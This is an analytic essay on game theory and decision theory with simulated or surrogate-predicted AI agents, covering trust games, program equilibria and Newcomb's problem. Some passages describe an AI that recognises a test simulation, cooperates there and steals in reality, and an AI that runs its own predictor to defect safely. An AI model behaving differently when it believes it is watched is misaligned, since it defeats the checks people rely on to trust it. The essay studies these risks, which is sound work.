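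The surrogate's measured accuracy can stay at 90% throughout. Alice might test it on a thousand ordinary AIs and find nothing wrong, because Bobble's version is not an ordinary AI. She needs to know how often the surrogate catches the version that Bobble chooses. Jagielski and colleagues' copies agreed with each other much less often on pictures altered to fool the target than on ordinary ones, even though nobody had designed those pictures to exploit differences between the copies.

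If Bobble can fool the surrogate at will, checking with it protects Alice no better than blind trust and costs her $100. She has to go back to using the exact copy for $7,000, and she gains $16,250 instead of $21,500. The difference of about $5,200 is what she pays for a prediction that Bobble can't manipulate (own arithmetic).

She might avoid paying it by keeping the surrogate secret, or by choosing one at random after Bobble has fixed its AI. Suppose Bobble's version is certain to fool one surrogate and has a 10% chance of fooling any other. If Alice picks from ten surrogates, that version gets through 19% of the time, which is above the 15% limit. If she picks from twenty, it gets through 14.5% of the time, just below the limit (own arithmetic). This works only if the surrogates have different weaknesses, and models trained on similar data may well have the same ones.

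An exact copy also has weaknesses that the model does not include. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other party might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. The AI might also recognize a simulation, cooperate in it, and then steal the real money. An AI that could do this more than one time in six would profit from defecting even if Alice checked every time (own arithmetic). Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that realistic test scenarios are hard to write.

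### When the copy reveals only the odds

Alice's $7,000 simulation predicts the AI's exact action, including the result of any random draw it makes. Without the AI's random seed, Alice can learn from a copy only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this weaker kind of simulation and finds that it can eliminate the benefit of simulating.

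Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate, which earns each of them $20,000, or defect and take the $100,000. For $2,000 she can learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating, because she still expects a profit. By the same reasoning, he could go down to 85%, where her expected profit just covers the $2,000 she spends on simulating. He can go even lower, to about 83.5%, because Alice has already spent that money when she sees the result, and she will trust any robot that gives her an expected profit above zero. But at that rate simulating costs her more than it earns, so she doesn't simulate and walks out, which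 is the same outcome as at the start.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this happens in every game where the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing its own. Such games would include many ordinary dealings with an agent, such as giving it access to an account and waiting to see what it does.

Simulation can still help if Alice has an option between full trust and no trust. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, for example by using a bank that is more secure but takes more in tax. Alice and Bob then each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only $25,000 if it defects. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88.3% of the time, Alice will switch from full to partial trust after simulating, and Bob will earn less. He therefore sets the cooperation rate at about 88.3%, where Alice still makes a profit.

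In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.3% robot, but 8% of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice simulates 31% of the time and sometimes trusts partially without checking. Their average gains are about $3,400 and $17,200 (frequencies and gains are own arithmetic, by the same method as before). Bob uses the defecting robot less often when simulation is cheaper.

The weaker simulation, which shows only the odds of each choice, is better when someone has to keep a secret. If the business partner picks a password at random, a copy that reproduces the random draw would reveal it, while the weaker kind would show only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games only the weaker kind creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

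The 2024 paper mentions two other kinds of game in which a player pays for an unreliable prediction. In *games with espionage*, the player buys a clue about the other's action that is only probably right. In *oracle games*, paying more raises the chance of learning the action. Both resemble the choice between a cheap surrogate and an expensive copy. The paper leaves to future work the case where Alice runs the copy several times and counts the results.

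### Agents that simulate each other

In all these games only one side can simulate. When both can, a new problem arises, which researchers usually illustrate with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Filan (2026) interviewed Oesterheld about a simple version in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. Each of two players can either take $1 or give the other $3. Each player does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, but if both take it they get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would get if both gave.

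Now suppose each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code. The earliest solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But any difference between the two programs, even an extra space, makes both defect.

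A sturdier program would run the other program, however it is written, then cooperate if the other cooperated and defect if the other defected. But if both players submit this program, player A's copy starts by running player B's, which starts by running A's, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple remedy. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its move. Each level of the nested simulation now has a chance ε of ending the chain. When one does, that program cooperates, and each program above it copies the cooperation, up to the real players.

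The number of levels, including the one that stops, averages 1/ε. With ε at 5%, that is 20 levels, or 19 simulations, but about one chain in 22 is longer than 60 levels (own arithmetic). The simulations can't run in parallel, because each program has to wait for the answer from the level below. If each simulation were a 50-step agent run costing $1.61, a decision would cost about $31 on average and, at 10 minutes per run, take over three hours (own arithmetic).

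A larger ε makes the chain shorter but gives more to opponents that don't cooperate. A program that always takes the dollar earns an average of 1 + 3ε dollars against Oesterheld's program, because it also gets $3 whenever that program cooperates without simulating it. Cooperating earns $3, so it is better as long as ε is below two-thirds. The players could therefore set ε at one half and need only two levels on average. Sustaining cooperation takes more simulation when the gain from it is smaller. If each player had to give up $2.70 to give the other $3, for example, ε would have to be below 10%, which means more than 10 levels on average (own arithmetic).

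Filan suggested in the interview that passing the question back and forth so many times is wasteful, and Oesterheld agreed. A program that recognized the same method in its opponent could skip the simulations, draw the number of levels at random and work out what would have happened. In the prisoner's dilemma it wouldn't need the number, since a chain of programs that all copy a cooperator always ends in cooperation. This shortcut requires a program to analyse its opponent's code, which is feasible for a short script but very difficult for a large neural network, and simulation is most useful for large neural networks.

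The number of simulations grows much faster with three or more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 5%, that average is 1.9. The tenth level alone would then contain about 600 simulations (own arithmetic), and the process may never finish.

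Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels there will be, and each simulated program receives a shortened version of the list, which puts the program on an earlier level. The process is then certain to end, but its expected running time is still infinite when ε is small, because the programs repeat the same simulations. Storing and reusing the results solves this. With three players and ten levels below the real one, a program would start about a million simulations without stored results, but only 30 of them would be different (own arithmetic).

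Shared random numbers also help the programs catch cheats. Suppose three players have agreed to cooperate and one of them submits a program that defects at random three-quarters of the time. If each program has its own random numbers, the others' simulations will match this program's rate of defection but not necessarily its actual choice each time. Some of the punishment then comes at the wrong moment, and Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which this makes cheating profitable.

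Another approach is to have both agents watch the same simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a device that simulates the two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma once and shows them the result before they play for real. This doesn't produce cooperation, because an agent that has just watched a simulation knows that it is not in one, so it can defect without affecting what the other agent does.

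The agents can cooperate if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running the next simulation. An agent that has watched a series of simulations therefore cannot tell whether it is real or part of a longer series that the real agents are watching. If it is simulated and defects, the agents watching it will see this and may defect in response. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is known to be stable.

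At a refusal rate of 1%, the device runs an average of 99 simulations, each with two agents (own arithmetic). The result can also be unfair. One agent could threaten to defect unless the other accepts being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and the other's best response could be to give in.

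## Newcomb's problem when the predictor is a copy or a surrogate

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expects the chooser to leave behind the $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor made its prediction by running a copy of the chooser, the chooser may wonder whether it is the copy. Recursive joint simulation relies on the same doubt about being real or simulated. The doubt usually doesn't arise if the predictor used a surrogate that takes less compute to run. Decision theorists disagree about whether the method of prediction should affect the choice when the accuracy is the same.

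### Lewis's replicas

Lewis removed everything he considered inessential from the problem. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided that the million depends on a process whose outcome could have been used to make one. He thought the best such process was simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or a row of beads on an abacus.

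The replica can also be imperfect, and the easiest kind to find is another person in the same position. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma is such a replica of the other, so each faces a Newcomb problem. The break-even accuracy is only 50.05%, so many such replicas exceed it.

Lewis would still take both boxes even if he were certain that he and the replica would choose alike, because his choice has no causal effect on what is in the box. A more accurate replica makes his choice stronger evidence of the contents but gives him no more control over them.

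Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined an exact double in another half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. He called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and argued that it is as good as real causation for ensuring that something happens. The argument relies on the double being exact, so it doesn't directly apply to a surrogate that agrees with the agent 75% of the time.

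### Original or copy?

Another argument for taking one box uses only ordinary causation. Aaronson published it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal, who had reached it independently, presented it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

Suppose the predictor runs a copy that goes through the same deliberation as the original. While deliberating, an agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the original, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking only that box gives up $1,000. If it is the copy, its choice causes the predictor to fill the original's opaque box or leave it empty.

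| The agent is | Effect on the original's payoff of taking one box instead of two |
| --- | --- |
| The original | −$1,000 |
| The copy | +$1,000,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out the average for an agent that considers the two possibilities equally likely:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff even if the agent is almost sure it isn't the copy, as long as the chance that it is the copy is above 1 in 1,001 (own arithmetic).

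Evidential decision theorists also take one box here, but they calculate a larger advantage from doing so, $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. They count both the effect of the agent's own choice and the good news that the other instance probably made the same choice.

In his 2006 paper, Neal used the argument to answer a well-known case for taking both boxes. Nozick had imagined a friend who can see into the boxes and would always advise taking both. Neal pointed out that if the agent is the copy, the friend may not exist, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

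### What the argument assumes

The agent must be unable to tell from its experience whether it is the copy. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. If the simulation had no experiences, anyone sure of having experiences would know they were the original. Neal thinks they should then treat the simulation like a statistical forecast and take both boxes.

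For a causal theorist to take only one box, the copy must also care what the original receives. If it doesn't, an agent that could be either one has a stake in its choice only if it is the original, so a causal theorist would again take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which one it is. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes the original and the simulation as "tethered together", with common interests.

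Because of this assumption, the argument doesn't justify cooperation between Lewis's prisoners. Each prisoner's choice determines what is in the other's box, just as the copy's choice determines what is in the original's. But each prisoner cares only about their own money, so a causal decision theorist still tells both to take the thousand.

Copying a person this closely is far beyond present technology and may be physically impossible. Neal notes that copying an AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer would be easy, since a predictor could run a duplicate in an identical artificial environment on a faster machine. However, he doubts that the right decision for an AI must be the same as for a human. For example, it is unclear whether identical runs on two computers would produce two conscious beings or one.

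The argument also changes slightly when the predictor runs several copies and predicts whatever the majority choose. If all the copies always take one box, no single copy's vote can change the result, so each has a small reason to take the extra $1,000 in case it is the original. Neal calculates that with three copies that can make independent random choices, the agent's best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which raises its average payoff to eight cents above $1,000,000.

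### When no copy runs

If a surrogate makes the prediction, no instance of the agent runs before the predictor fills the box. An agent that knows this also knows that it is the original, so taking one box costs it $1,000. This is true even if the surrogate is as accurate as a copy.

Some surrogates still leave an agent unsure whether it is the surrogate or the original. A four-bit copy of a model reasons in much the same way as the original, so an agent would have trouble telling from its own reasoning which it was. It could more easily rule out being a small student model that outputs an action without reasoning, because the agent is reasoning.

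A copy with a limit on its reasoning falls between a full copy and a surrogate. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor's copy must answer within 1,000 tokens. During those tokens the agent may be the copy, so it has a causal reason to take only one box. By token 1,001 it knows that it is the original and has a causal reason to take both. An agent that follows this reasoning would collect $1,001,000, because the limited copy, unlike a full one, would have stopped just before the agent changed its mind.

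Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor has to be a copy, because a person could base the choice on anything, such as whether the names in a childhood memory have an odd number of letters in total. Anyone who can predict that choice must be able to predict everything else about the person, a property he called "you-complete". A commenter objected that only a small part of the brain might matter, and later joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it.

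The commenter seems to be right when the predictor needs only modest accuracy. Xu and colleagues' small model matched most of its target's actions without running the target, and Newcomb's problem requires a predictor to be right only slightly more than half the time. Neal holds that only near-perfect prediction needs a simulation, and that a predictor could do fairly well with statistics about groups of people.

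Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor might use church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. People who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, but only because something in their background influenced both their choice and the prediction. Neal compares this to a *smoking lesion*, an imaginary medical condition that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless there, so giving it up would not prevent the cancer, and he thinks taking one box would be just as pointless.

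A distilled student's prediction has a similar causal history. The target's weights produced the answers used to train the student, and the same weights now produce the target's choice. By Neal's reasoning, the target should take both boxes.

An agent that follows causal decision theory can still benefit from changing its disposition if it does so early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that such an agent would gladly bind itself to take one box before the predictor examines it. If the predictor uses a copy, the agent can do this at any time before the copy is made. If the predictor uses a student, the agent must do it before the training answers are collected, because a later change would not affect the prediction until the student was retrained.

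### When only the correlation counts

Evidential decision theorists take one box if the predictor is right 75% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. Their decision doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it is the same for a distilled student and a noisy copy.

The method can still matter indirectly, because it affects what the agent can find out. In a story Neal discusses, the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so evidential theorists would also take both boxes.

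An AI agent could be in this position if it had access to the surrogate. It could run the small model on its own situation, see the prediction, and take both boxes either way. It would have more trouble doing this with an exact copy, because the copy would also try to run a copy, leading to the same endless regress as two programs that simulate each other.

### Computing the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory*. A functional decision theorist treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results wherever that function, or an accurate model of it, is run.

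Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336, the other will show the same, although neither affects the other. They call this *subjunctive dependence*, since both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

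On this theory, an agent facing an exact copy should take one box even if it knows that it is the original, because it can't suppose that its function gives one answer in the original and another in the copy. An agent following the theory would smoke in the lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's decision. If the predictor uses an imperfect model of the agent, the prediction still depends on the agent's decision, but less strongly.

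The theories can be compared using a student that is right 75% of the time. It predicts "one box" for 75% of agents that take one box and for 25% of those that take both, a gap of 50 percentage points. Taking one box is better if

g × $1,000,000 > $1,000

where g is the part of that gap that the theory counts. Evidential theorists count all 50 points, and causal theorists count none. Functional theorists count only the part that comes from subjunctive dependence (own arithmetic).

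The size of that part depends on how the student reaches its answer. If its training data included the target's answer to this problem, the student is like a scribe who writes down what a calculator shows, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's example of dependence. A student that had never seen the problem but weighed the same considerations as the target would resemble an imperfect calculator. If the student had learned only that agents from a certain developer usually take one box, its success would be closer to a mere correlation, and so would agreement that came from subliminal learning.

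An experiment could give a rough estimate of the dependence. Stanton and colleagues compared each teacher's student with a second student from a different teacher. If such a second student predicted the target correctly 65% of the time, a gap of 30 points, then 20 of the first student's 50 points would come from learning from this particular target (own arithmetic). Some of the other 30 could also be dependence, because two unrelated models might arrive at the same way of deciding, much as Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens might discover arithmetic independently.

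A student's 75% agreement with the agent could therefore come from partial dependence, shared training or both, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. With the usual payoffs, this hardly matters. The part of the gap due to dependence only has to exceed a tenth of a percentage point to justify taking one box, so even a 1% chance that the whole gap is dependence is enough. It matters more when the transparent box holds $400,000. An evidential theorist would still take one box, expecting $750,000 rather than the $650,000 expected from taking both. A functional theorist who attributed half the gap to dependence would take both, because those 25 percentage points would add only $250,000 to the expected payoff of taking one box (own arithmetic).

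The table applies the theories to the usual payoffs, for an agent that hasn't seen the prediction.

| Source of the prediction | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy, and the agent may be the copy | One box | One box | One box |
| Exact copy, and the agent knows it is the original | Both | One box | One box |
| Distilled student, right 75% of the time | Both | One box | One box, unless the agreement is almost certainly mere correlation |
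| Group statistics, right 75% of the time | Both | One box | Both, if the link is mere correlation |

### Objections to the functional theory

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their theory lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a function's output on a given input had been different. That output is a matter of logic, so the question is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. They call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They reply that mathematicians reason well enough about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that people have some ability to tell when others are predicting them. For a distilled student, the difficulty is deciding which of the target's past answers would also have been different, and therefore what the student would have learned.

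The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that no sharp line separates a predictor from a statistical regularity. A series of tiny changes could turn a lesion into a predictor, and at some point functional decision theory's advice would suddenly switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Distilled students seem to lie somewhere along this series. Yudkowsky and Soares's view that dependence can be weak is a partial reply, because the value of taking one box could then rise gradually. The advice would still switch at some point, but so would an evidential theorist's, when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

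MacAskill also denied that there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Whether it does the same sums depends on what its users mean by the sign. A defender could answer that the convention doesn't matter, since anyone who knows it can translate one display into the other, but this makes it harder to say which reliable correlations the theory should ignore.

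Other objections concern what the theory recommends. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described a man who is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have existed, so it recommends having them even though he will be miserable. The father computes the same function as his son without predicting anyone.

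In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if the simulated agent took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, but functional decision theory still recommends taking that box. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong, since the agent could live by paying $100.

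Yudkowsky and Soares had already defended a milder choice of this kind, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million in the other box. They judge a theory by how well its followers do on average, and a predictor will nearly always fill the box for agents it expects to leave the $1,000. By the same standard, agents that would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, and they save $100. The critics judge the choice by its effect on the agent now looking at the bomb.
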